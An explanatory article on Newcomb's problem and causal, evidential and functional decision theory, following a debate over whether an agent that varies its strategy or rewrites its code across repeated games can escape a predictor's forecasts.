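# Whether an agent can escape a predictor's forecasts by varying its strategy

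## Predictors, repeated encounters and what escape could mean

In decision theory, a predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The best-known example is in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Most of the literature is about what an agent should do when it meets a predictor once. An agent that meets the same predictor many times can also look at what happened and play differently next time. Whether this lets it escape the forecasts depends on what links a forecast to a choice and on what counts as escape.

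### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, which many sources call Omega, has already made its forecast and left. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

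Nozick's version already bases the player's confidence in the predictor on its past record. The predictor has often correctly predicted the player's own choices, never wrongly as far as the player knows, and has often correctly predicted what other people did with the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that Nozick gave no number and wrote only of "enormous confidence", and they substitute a 90% record so that they can calculate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use 99%. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an explanatory website, supposes 67 earlier trials without an error.

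In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. A "Professor Laplace" foresaw every choice.

So the problem includes a history of encounters, but most authors do not let the player consider future ones. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, explicitly stipulates that only the money from a single episode matters, so that nobody chooses with later forecasts in mind. He adds that this probably limits each person to one episode. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, finds Nozick's description ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. He thinks this helps to explain why intuitions divide between taking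 both boxes, which is right if the game happens once, and taking one box, which is right if it repeats indefinitely.

### How accurate the predictor must be

Let r be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer gets the million when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong:

expected payoff given one-boxing = r × 1,000,000

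A two-boxer gets the $1,000 in any case, and the million as well when the forecast is wrong:

expected payoff given two-boxing = 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000

The first is larger when 2r × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, which means

r > 1/2 + 1,000 / (2 × 1,000,000) = 0.5005

At r = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. With these stakes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor does only slightly better than a coin. The threshold depends on the ratio between the boxes. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, r would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick presumed that at 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

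The r in these formulas has to be the player's own probability, given everything the player knows, which can differ from the predictor's success rate across a population. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story from other philosophers. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates in the audience clearly favour taking both boxes. She can therefore infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Neal concludes that she does not face Newcomb's problem, however good the oracle's record is.

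### Three theories of what to do

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

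An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. Learning that it had taken only the opaque box would be good news, because the predictor would then probably have filled that box. Given the conditional payoffs above, an EDT agent one-boxes whenever r is over 0.5005.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed functional decision theory (FDT), one of a family of logical decision theories, which count the logical as well as the causal consequences of a decision. An FDT agent considers its decision function, the mathematical mapping from its beliefs, goals and observations to its choice. It picks the output that has the best consequences wherever anyone computes or models that function, and a competent predictor has already modelled it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agent and predictor to two calculators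 on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither causes the other's result. They call this link between forecast and choice "subjunctive dependence". In Newcomb's problem, when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

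EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the relevant difference between the two problems is that a predictor, unlike a lesion, builds a model of the agent and reasons about it. A forecaster who only tallies the agent's past actions is hard to classify this way, because the forecaster has no model of the agent's reasoning, yet that reasoning produced every action in the tally.

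### Two kinds of predictor

A model-based predictor reads, simulates or reasons about the agent's decision procedure. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, builds some representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases its forecast on that. Leslie's Professor Laplace has a computer model of the player that runs faster than the player does. In a deterministic world, this would explain twenty thousand correct forecasts of choices that felt random. Leslie concedes that such a model would be hard to build. It would have to include trivial stimuli from the surroundings, since these might tip the player one way or the other, and X-raying a brain in enough detail would seemingly destroy it.

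A record-based predictor extrapolates from the agent's past choices without modelling how the agent made them. The simplest one forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice.

Neal describes a similar predictor that relies on the records of other people. It sorts players into categories by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it forecasts from how often people in each category take one box. In one of his worked examples, 80% of the population are in a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts one-boxing for the second group, and predicts it for about 14% of the first group, chosen at random, it is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That is far above the threshold, though the predictor uses no information about how any of these people think. Neal does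 not believe that such methods could reach near-perfect accuracy. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the players' thoughts to do that.

A player who knows only that the predictor has usually been right cannot tell whether it relies on records or on a model. If most people act out of habit, a record-based predictor will do well with them, but that success is weak evidence of how well it would predict someone who keeps changing strategy. Leslie's twenty thousand encounters are much better evidence of a model, because the player was trying to be unpredictable in so many of them.

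### Strategy, policy and source code

"The agent changed what it does" can mean several things. Consider a player who runs this small program:

- If this is the first encounter, take one box.
- If the opaque box was full last time, take both boxes.
- If the opaque box was empty last time, take one box.

An action is a single physical act, such as picking up both boxes in the second encounter. The history is everything the agent has observed so far, including its own past choices and their payoffs. A strategy is how the agent chooses its action in a given encounter. For this program strategy and action amount to the same thing, but they differ for a player who decides by tossing a coin, because the same strategy can lead to different actions.

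The policy is the rule that gives a choice for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The source code is the program itself, here the three lines above. Swapping the second and third lines would change the source code but leave the policy the same. Replacing all three with "take both boxes" would change the policy as well.

The player running this program takes one box, finds a million dollars, and takes both boxes the next time, so an onlooker might think it has learned from experience and become greedy. Its strategy changes between the two encounters because its history is different, but its policy and source code stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent does not imagine its decision function giving one output today and another tomorrow on the same input. In a second encounter, the input is different. They also mention that in their preferred version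 of the theory, agents choose among policies, which they define as mappings from observations to actions, although the difference does not affect the problems in their paper.

An agent that rewrites its own code after a bad result is harder to describe. One could call the rewritten program a new procedure, or the output of a larger, unchanged program that included the rule for rewriting from the start.

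### What would count as escape

Escaping a predictor could mean making its forecasts wrong. It could also mean making the forecasts independent of the agent's decision procedure, so that the predictor would have forecast the same thing whatever procedure the agent was running. Or it could mean earning more than a predictable agent earns. These outcomes don't always occur together, as the small program shows.

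Against a predictor that copies the player's last choice and starts by expecting one-boxing, the program's choices run one, both, both, one, and then repeat. The forecasts run one, one, both, both. The predictor is right half the time, for one-boxing and two-boxing alike, so the program has reduced its accuracy to that of a coin flip, just below the 0.5005 threshold. The forecasts still depend on the program, because each one after the first copies the program's previous choice. The player averages only $500,500 an encounter, compared with $1,000,000 for someone who always takes one box. A model-based predictor that reads the program's three lines gets every forecast right, and the player's average is again $500,500.

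The philosophy student on the game show is in nearly the opposite position. The oracle based its forecast on her course of study, so privately changing how she makes decisions would not have altered it. The forecast was in that sense independent of her decision procedure, but it was still correct, and she received $1,000.

A steady one-boxer is about as predictable as a player can be and still collects the million every time. A player can earn more only when the predictor wrongly expects one box and the player takes both, which adds $1,000. An empty box costs the player at least $999,000 compared with steady one-boxing, so it takes at least 999 successful deceptions to offset one failure.

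The question of a changing strategy arose in a dispute over when a forecast depends on the agent it concerns. In 2020 Stephen Casper argued on LessWrong that a forecast depends on an agent, in the sense that matters for FDT, to the extent that it rests on correlations that choosing different source code could not "confound", or cause to fail. A critic who writes as Heighn objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of dependence already covers a predictor who has only watched past games, because the same decision procedure produces both the past choices and the present one. Casper agreed for a player who decides independently each time, but he was more interested in a player who can change strategy between games. He argued that a player trying to confound Omega in this way should not regard its choices and Omega's forecasts as dependent.

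## The shared-function view: past and present choices come from one procedure

Heighn was defending the definition in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, under which the behaviour of two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depends" on that function. Strictly, then, the forecast and the choice both depend on a function that the agent and the predictor's model of the agent compute, and neither depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of the function as a separate object only to keep the exposition simple, and they take no position on whether such objects exist. Some critics doubt that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes.

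If past and present choices are linked because the same function produces both, an agent can't break that link just by choosing differently from last time. One function can produce many different choices, and a predictor with a good model of the function can work out each of them.

### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

The two calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 may differ in design, since only the sum has to be the same. In the same way, an agent could rewrite all of its source code, and a forecast based on the old program would be just as accurate as long as the new program made the same choice in every situation.

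The calculators don't have to be perfect either. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry. Likewise, an imperfect model in the predictor or some randomness in the agent weakens the link between forecast and choice but doesn't remove it. Two calculators would also agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth share a good deal of history, but Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two that agree on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently.

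They then imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever it shows. Her note depends on the output causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose also that the Parisian calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours are merely correlated.

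The scribe fits the wording of the definition awkwardly because she does no arithmetic, so she isn't obviously computing the same function as the calculator. In practice, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to apply a broader test by asking whether something would have been different if the function had given a different output. The scribe's note passes this test, but the colour of the Tokyo calculator doesn't. The broader test matters for record-based predictors, which are much more like the scribe than a second calculator.

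### Death's appointment book

Levinstein and Soares (2020) published the philosophical statement of the definition in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. On their account, separate implementations of one function have the same results even in counterfactual situations, for logical rather than causal reasons. In their main example, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted the agent's choice, must go to the city he predicted, and is never wrong. An FDT agent reasons that if its decision algorithm produced "flee", Death would be waiting in Aleppo. It will die either way, so it stays and saves the dollar.

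In the 2017 conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein wrote that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. The later journal manuscript no longer requires this. Death may simply look the agent up in an appointment book, without knowing anything about how the agent decides. If the agent believes that the book is reliable, they argue, it should also believe that the entry depends on its decision procedure, so that the book lists "Damascus" because the procedure outputs "stay".

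The shared-function view applies only when the forecast depends on the agent's procedure. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that a predictor bases its forecast only on eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because no output of its procedure would have changed the forecast. The philosophy student on the game show is in the same position.

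The appointment book helps extend the theory to predictors that do no modelling, but the argument for it is incomplete, because reliability alone can't show that a forecast depends on the agent's procedure. The eye-colour predictor is also reliable, since it predicts 99% of blue-eyed people correctly. An entry depends on the procedure only if it would have been different had the procedure given a different output, and that depends on how the entry got into the book.

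### The same function on a new input

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a decision function, by logical necessity, always gives the same output on the same input. There is no possible world in which it gives a different one, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Its output may differ on other inputs, but it is still the same function, just as a calculator is still adding when it shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 and then 12 for 5 + 7.

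In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the input includes the agent's probabilities, its utilities (how much it values each outcome) and its observations. Almost anything that would ordinarily explain a change of strategy is therefore a change in the input, such as losing money last time, growing more suspicious of the predictor, or noticing a pattern in the forecasts. The function may well stay the same, as with the small program in the previous section, and a predictor that knows both the function and the new input can still forecast the choice.

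A player who plans to grab the second box at the last moment is imagining that the action changes while the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, although the true sum is still 7336. If the player does grab the second box, that choice is the output of the player's function on that input, and a competent predictor will have foreseen it.

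### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares make the theory precise with a formula, FDT(P, G, x), which they build from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It has three inputs:

- P is the agent's probability distribution, which describes its beliefs. These include beliefs about ordinary facts, such as whether the opaque box is full, and about the outputs of mathematical functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048.
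- G is a graph with arrows between the variables in P. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In a CDT agent's graph all the arrows are causal, while an FDT agent's graph has logical ones as well.
- x is the agent's observation history.

One variable in the agent's model stands for the output of its own decision function, given P, G and x. Call this variable N(x). The agent's choice is then

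FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[ V | do(N(x) = a) ]

where V is the value of the outcome and E is the expected value. The "do" is Pearl's operator for an intervention. To apply it, the agent sets N(x) to a, follows the arrows that lead out of N(x), recalculates every variable it reaches, and leaves all the others alone.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from N(x) to both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the probability of a full box is 0.99 when the agent hypothetically sets N(x) to one-boxing and 0.01 when it sets N(x) to two-boxing. These two hypotheticals give the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 in the previous section.

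A CDT agent uses a different formula:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following causal decision theory intervenes on its physical act. No causal arrow leads from the act to the forecast, so the probability of a full box is the same whether the agent imagines taking one box or both, and it takes both. Soares and Levinstein's slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They argue that the agent is deciding what its deliberation will conclude, and that a good predictor's model of that deliberation reaches the same conclusion. If the agent changed only the act in its hypotheticals, it would be imagining that a reliable predictor gets this forecast wrong.

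An FDT agent leaves the other $1,000 even when it is nearly certain that it will take only the opaque box, and so nearly certain that this box is full. When it evaluates taking both boxes, it considers the case in which its function outputs two-boxing, and in that case the opaque box is probably empty.

The formula's weakest point is that it works only if G is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for discovering from observation which things depend logically on which others. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

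### What a new observation changes

CDT and FDT agents also respond differently to what they observe. When a CDT agent's history grows from x to y, it conditions its probabilities on y rather than x. An FDT agent instead changes the variable it intervenes on from N(x) to N(y).

Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect with Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent's model now contains two output variables, N(full) and N(empty). An agent that sees both boxes full intervenes on N(full).

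Suppose it sets N(full) to one-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor is right, the box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 she is wrong, and the agent sees an empty box. N(empty) then determines what it does, and it takes both boxes for $1,000. The expected payoff is

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

If the agent sets N(full) to two-boxing, an accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets the extra million only when she makes a mistake:

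0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

So the FDT agent takes one box even though it can see a million dollars in it and another $1,000 beside it. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the FDT agent's choice may seem strange, but they argue that an agent inclined to take both boxes on seeing a full one will see an empty one 99 times out of 100. Whether the agent sees a full box depends partly on what it would do if it saw one. It would ignore this dependence if it treated the observation as settled before choosing.

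The same applies to an agent's record in a series of games. What it saw in earlier rounds may result from forecasts about its own function. Its history also grows with every game, so it intervenes on a different variable each time. If hn is its history before game n, the agent intervenes on N(h1) before the first game and on N(h101) before game 101. Whether setting one of these variables also changes the other depends on the arrows in G, which the formula does not specify.

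### Choosing a whole policy

In the policy version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent sets the output of its function to a policy rather than a single act, then applies the policy to what it has observed. As far as they can tell, this change matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

The policy version is useful for repeated encounters because a policy includes every change of strategy the agent might make. Suppose an agent plays three games and remembers everything. Each game can end in four ways, since the agent takes one box or both, and the opaque box is either full or empty. There is one possible history before the first game, four before the second, and 16 before the third, for a total of 21. A policy without randomness assigns one of two choices to each history, so there are 2 to the power of 21 such policies, or about 2.1 million.

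Only two of these make the same choice whatever happens. The others vary the choice with the history, but each is still one fixed mapping. One policy is to take a single box in the first two games to build trust, then take both in the third. A predictor that had modelled this policy correctly would fill the box twice and leave it empty the third time. An agent that compares whole policies takes this into account before the first game, because it evaluates each policy together with all the forecasts the policy would lead to.

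### Imagining a different function

An agent might still hope to escape by using a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of their theory, FDT′, in which agents ask what would happen if they used a different function. They bring it up for another reason. Ordinary FDT requires an agent to reason about logical impossibilities. If the agent's function outputs one-boxing on some input, supposing that it outputs two-boxing on that input is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and there is no satisfactory theory of how to reason about them. FDT′ seems to avoid this problem, because an agent could run a different function without contradiction.

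The FDT′ agent actually runs a function d. It goes through a set of other functions, f1, f2 and so on, and considers how much utility it would get by running each one instead of d. It then imitates the best of them. The set does not include d, because d does the searching.

In Newcomb's problem, this agent faces a predictor that has forecast the output of d. Suppose the agent imagines running f1, which takes one box, with nothing else changed. In this hypothetical the predictor has still forecast what d does, so the forecast no longer corresponds to the choice. To preserve the correspondence, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d makes the predictions they would make if d behaved like f1. But it is logically impossible for d to behave like f1, so the agent is again reasoning about a counterpossible.

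Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT′ doesn't avoid any difficulty. They consider the problem with counterpossibles technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't provide the missing method for doing it.

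A variable for an agent's function is easy to confuse with a variable for the function's output. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds to causal models a variable for the decision theory an agent follows, and likens it to the variable that Levinstein and Soares use. But the values of the paper's variable are theories such as EDT and CDT, whereas an FDT agent sets Levinstein and Soares's variable to an act, such as staying in Damascus.

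The argument against FDT′ also applies to an agent that replaces its decision function between games. If the agent uses f1 on Monday and f2 on Tuesday, some procedure chose the replacement, and a good model-based predictor has to model that procedure, which is d. It can then forecast the switch just as it forecasts the choice of boxes. A predictor that has modelled only f1 will miss the switch. Casper's definition, which is about choosing different source code, starts from possibilities like this.

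### A predictor that only counts

Heighn's example tests the shared-function view on a predictor that uses only the player's past choices. Omega has counted how often the player took one box in 100 earlier games. If the share is above 50%, Omega forecasts one-boxing and fills the opaque box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. Omega doesn't simulate the player or know how the player decides.

On a narrow reading of the definition, there is no dependence here, because Omega isn't computing the player's function. Heighn replies that the player's earlier selves were computing it. The forecast depends causally on the tally, which depends causally on the 100 earlier choices, much as the scribe's note depends on what the calculator shows. Each of those choices came from a past self running the same decision procedure as the present self, so the past and present selves are like 101 calculators working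 on the same sum.

If the procedure outputs two-boxing, every past self took both boxes, so the tally is zero, Omega leaves the opaque box empty, and the player gets $1,000. If it outputs one-boxing, the tally is 100 and the player gets $1,000,000. A perfect model-based predictor would produce the same payoffs, so an FDT agent takes one box, unless it knows the 50% rule and can profit by taking both in a minority of games.

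Heighn argues that whatever the procedure outputs now, it also output during the 100 games. A CDT agent would object that those games are over and that nothing it does now can alter the count. Heighn can accept this, because the argument doesn't involve backward causation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about one agent over time. They imagine someone for whom getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and takes a few dozen gym visits, while skipping a session is worth $1,000. A CDT agent always skips, because going today would neither guarantee its future visits nor be necessary for them. An FDT agent goes, because it expects to decide next week as it decides today. In an exchange with a reader, published by MIRI (Yudkowsky and Soares's institute), Soares treats keeping a New Year's resolution as a problem of cooperating with his future selves, whom he calls his "twins".

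Both examples come with a qualification. The person at the gym can reason this way if today's decision and tomorrow's do not differ in any relevant way. Soares says only that his future selves reason "more or less" as he does.

Heighn's argument needs a similar condition. Let f be the player's procedure and h1 to h101 the player's observations before each game. Omega counts how many of f(h1) to f(h100) are one-boxing. The present choice, f(h101), is not in the count. If the player forgets each game or ignores earlier results, the procedure in effect receives the same input every time, and all 101 outputs agree. If the player remembers and uses earlier results, every input is different, and the definition does not guarantee that the outputs match.

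The tally still depends on f in that case, because f produced every entry in it. But unless the earlier choices split evenly, Omega's forecast is right only if f gives the same output now as in most of the earlier games. The argument therefore assumes that f gives the same output from game to game. In the exchange with Casper, Heighn accepted that if a player's strategy uses past games as data and so varies between games, there may be only partial dependence or none.

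## The source-code view: a forecast depends on you only if new code could not spoil it

Casper's definition of dependence comes from a different idea of what decision theory is for. In his view, its purpose is to work out what source code an agent should be running, rather than what the agent should choose "with some sort of unpredictable free will". A forecast matters to the agent only to the extent that it responds to that code, and Casper tests for this by asking whether someone free to choose the code could make the forecast fail.

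### Choosing code instead of a box

Casper argues that if Omega predicts a player well, the player is executing its code rather than really making a free choice. If that code takes both boxes, Omega has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the most the player can now get is the $1,000 in the other box. Casper therefore agrees with defenders of CDT that a two-boxer makes the best choice still available, but holds that the mistake was being a CDT agent in the first place.

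The code exists before the forecast and causes it, because Omega has examined the code or a model of it. The same code later causes the choice, so nothing in this account happens backwards in time. Casper describes FDT as using CDT to pick the code that will enter the game, and he would have preferred to call it "meta-causal" rather than "functional".

He applies the idea to a problem from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, which will kill anyone who takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

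MacAskill thinks the agent should take Right. Casper instead compares the programs an agent could run. An agent whose program takes Right pays $100 nearly every time. An agent whose program takes Left even when there is a bomb will almost never see one, and dies only if the predictor has made a mistake. The expected cost of that program is the value of the agent's life divided by 10^24, which is less than $100 unless the life is worth more than $10^26.

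The calculation assumes a lot about the predictor. Casper stipulates that someone wrote the agent's code long ago, that the predictor understood it and ran a faithful simulation, and that the code has not changed since. Without these assumptions, he says, it is unclear how the predictor made the forecast or which group of agents the tiny error rate applies to. The agent then can't tell whether different code would have led to a different forecast.

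### Which correlations new code can spoil

Casper's definition is meant for these unclear cases. A predictor P subjunctively depends on an agent A to the extent that P predicts A's actions from correlations that "cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Applying the definition means asking whether a designer who writes the agent's code could write any program that would make the forecasts stop matching the agent's choices.

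Casper's first example is the predictor that looks only at eye colour. In his version, 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, so the predictor is as accurate for them as for blue-eyed people. If the designer gives a blue-eyed agent a program that takes one box, the predictor still predicts two-boxing, wrongly, so its forecast didn't depend on the agent.

Defenders of FDT used examples like this to answer MacAskill, who had pointed out that a predictor might do well without running anything equivalent to the agent's decision procedure. They replied that such a predictor relies on "mere statistical correlations", which an FDT agent can ignore. Casper thinks this reply goes too far. He imagines a predictor that watches how an agent behaves in other Newcomb-like situations, infers what its code is probably like, and forecasts its next choice better than chance. If the designer had written a two-boxing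 program instead of a one-boxing program, the predictor would have observed different behavior and made a different forecast. The forecast therefore depends on the code, even though the predictor never learns what function the agent computes.

Casper thought this predictor fell outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. After Heighn gave the example of the 100 earlier games, Casper conceded that he had been criticising something closer to MacAskill's version than to theirs. In his defence, he noted that their paper gives no example of the minimal conditions for dependence.

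Casper stipulates that the agent's code is fixed, but the example needs another condition, because a fixed program can count games. "Take one box in the first 100 games and both boxes in game 101" is a fixed program, and it will spoil the forecast of a predictor that has seen only the first 100 games. The correlation will hold for any program the designer chooses only if every available program has to treat the observed games and the forecast game alike, perhaps because the agent can't tell which is which.

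### Dependence by degrees

The words "to the extent that" allow for partial dependence. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's code in 70 games out of 100 and goes by eye colour in the other 30. If a blue-eyed agent doesn't toss coins, its designer can make at most 30 of the forecasts wrong, so the forecasts depend largely but not completely on the agent. Casper doesn't say how to measure the extent in general, and a proportion of games is only one possible measure.

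A predictor's accuracy doesn't show whether its forecasts depend on the agent. A predictor that reads code and misreads it 1% of the time is right about as often as the one that looks at eye color. But new code could make the eye-color predictor wrong about every blue-eyed agent, while it could barely change the code reader's accuracy.

Under this definition, whether a forecast depends on the agent also varies with the predictor and the designer. The counting program above fools a predictor who has only watched the agent but not one who has read the program, so one predictor's forecasts can depend on the agent while another's don't. Casper says in the comments on his post that a correlation may hold for nearly all the agents a predictor normally deals with and still fail for one whose designer set out to break it.

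Heighn was not persuaded that the new definition was needed, having not yet seen an important decision problem that it covered and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition did not. Heighn also objected to the word "predictor", since subjunctive dependence isn't always about predicting future actions. The two distant calculators, for example, depend on the same function although neither forecasts the other. Finally, Heighn doubted that a decision procedure could make a difference in two places without the original kind of dependence, because a procedure can affect the world only if something computes at least part of it.

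### Casper and Heighn on changing strategy

Casper replied with the case of a player who has taken one box in 100 games and is now free to change strategy. He thinks his definition correctly implies that a player trying to beat Omega in this case should not regard the player's choices and Omega's forecasts as dependent.

Casper finds Yudkowsky and Soares's definition less clear here. The player might say that predictions and actions have been dependent "so far", but Casper doubts that this is right. Or the player might wait until all the games are over to decide whether there was dependence, but Casper calls this silly. He concludes that his own definition may be more practical.

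Heighn agreed about what Casper's definition implies, but pointed out that the player's source code also ran in the earlier games and so affected Omega indirectly. Heighn then asked whether Casper meant that the code itself changes. If it does, there is no dependence, or no full dependence, under either definition. Heighn thought full dependence also fails under both definitions if the code stays the same but the strategy varies because the player uses the earlier games as data.

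They agree about the player who does the same thing in every game, and they agree that a player who varies does not fully share Omega's fate. They still disagree about whether Casper's definition adds anything, partly because "dependence" can mean two things here. The counting program shows the difference.

That program takes one box 100 times and then takes both. Omega's forecast for game 101 is wrong, so new code can spoil the correlation, and by Casper's definition the forecast does not depend on the agent, at least in that game. But the forecast, though wrong, would have been different with different code. Omega filled the box because the program had taken one box 100 times, and would have left it empty if the designer had written a program that always takes both.

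Casper defends his definition by arguing that the choice of code matters only to predictions that respond to it. By that standard, the forecast for game 101 does depend on the code. But his definition is stricter, since it also requires that no choice of code could make the forecast differ from the action. A player who took "no dependence" to mean that its code made no difference to the forecasts would overlook why its box was full.

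Heighn may also have conceded too much about a player whose code stays the same, because under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition that player's choices still depend on a single function even when the choices differ.

Neither definition requires the player to wait for the last game. How Omega makes its forecasts and which programs the player might be running determine, before game 101, whether the forecasts depend on the player. The player may not know these things, and further games could provide evidence about them, but that is ordinary uncertainty about Omega.

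### Can an agent choose its code?

A defender of logical decision theory, commenting on Casper's post, objected to the idea that decision theory is about what code to run. When an agent following a logical decision theory makes a decision, its source code and decision rule stay the same, and it chooses which output that fixed algorithm gives.

The commenter illustrates this with two offers. Omega will pay $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that the agent would raise its hand now. Someone else will pay $1,000 if the agent keeps its hand still. An agent following logical decision theory raises its hand because its decision determines what the past state implied, even though it doesn't change the past. A CDT agent keeps its hand still because it thinks it is too late, though it would have rewritten itself to raise its hand if it could have done so more than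 a minute ago.

The example counts against Casper's description of FDT as CDT applied to the choice of code. A CDT agent choosing new code considers only forecasts that the new code can still affect. If Omega has already made its forecast, the agent has no reason to install a one-boxing program, but an FDT agent takes one box anyway. Casper's description works only if someone chooses the code before every relevant forecast, and real agents don't begin by choosing their own code. Another reader saw a regress, because the choice of code would have to come from earlier code, and that from code earlier still. One reply was that an agent never chooses its code but does determine how the code behaves, and that predictions depend on that behaviour.

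*Towards a New Decision Theory* sets up the problem in a way that avoids the regress. An AI's decision algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. In this setup, when an agent meets a predictor many times, X includes the earlier games, so the agent can respond to them without choosing a new S.

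The commenter also separates the code that is most useful to have from the code that is rational. Suppose a being called Alpha reads agents' source code. It rewards only agents that choose by computing which option comes first alphabetically, and it punishes those that reach the same choice by any other computation. The most useful code is then "Alphabetizing Decision Theory". An agent following logical decision theory would agree that this code is useful but would still call it irrational. If decision theory were only about which code to run, Alphabetizing Decision Theory would be the correct theory for anyone about to meet Alpha.

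Casper has a similar example, in which mind police read an agent's code and destroy the agent if it uses a particular decision theory. He accepts that no sensible theory always recommends itself, because for any theory there could be police who punish it. He therefore distinguishes static decision theories, which never overwrite themselves, from "autoupdatable" ones, which might. He adds that other police could target the autoupdatable ones.

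Omega forecasts a choice of boxes, but Alpha and the mind police do not. An accurate Omega would treat two programs with the same policy alike, so choosing between programs has the same payoffs as choosing between policies. Casper's question about code is therefore harmless in Omega's case, and it leads to different advice only when someone rewards or punishes the code itself.

*functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* rejects the approach more bluntly, on the grounds that decision theories are not about how to program an AI. A commenter objected that to argue this is to "define your way to victory". A reader who summarised Casper's post for a newsletter liked his test but noted that FDT should also apply to humans, who have no control over their source code. Casper replied that people can adopt new habits or ways of thinking. But habits are much harder to replace than programs,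 so a person trying to spoil a forecast may have far fewer options than an AI's designer.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A program that can edit itself has more options than a person does. Casper speculated that an agent might temporarily change its actions and source code to evade predictors that were exploiting its regularities, but a commenter doubted it. An agent that rewrites itself does cut the link between its past behaviour and its current code, but only to the extent that the predictor suspects the rewriting, because otherwise the predictor keeps using the old record.

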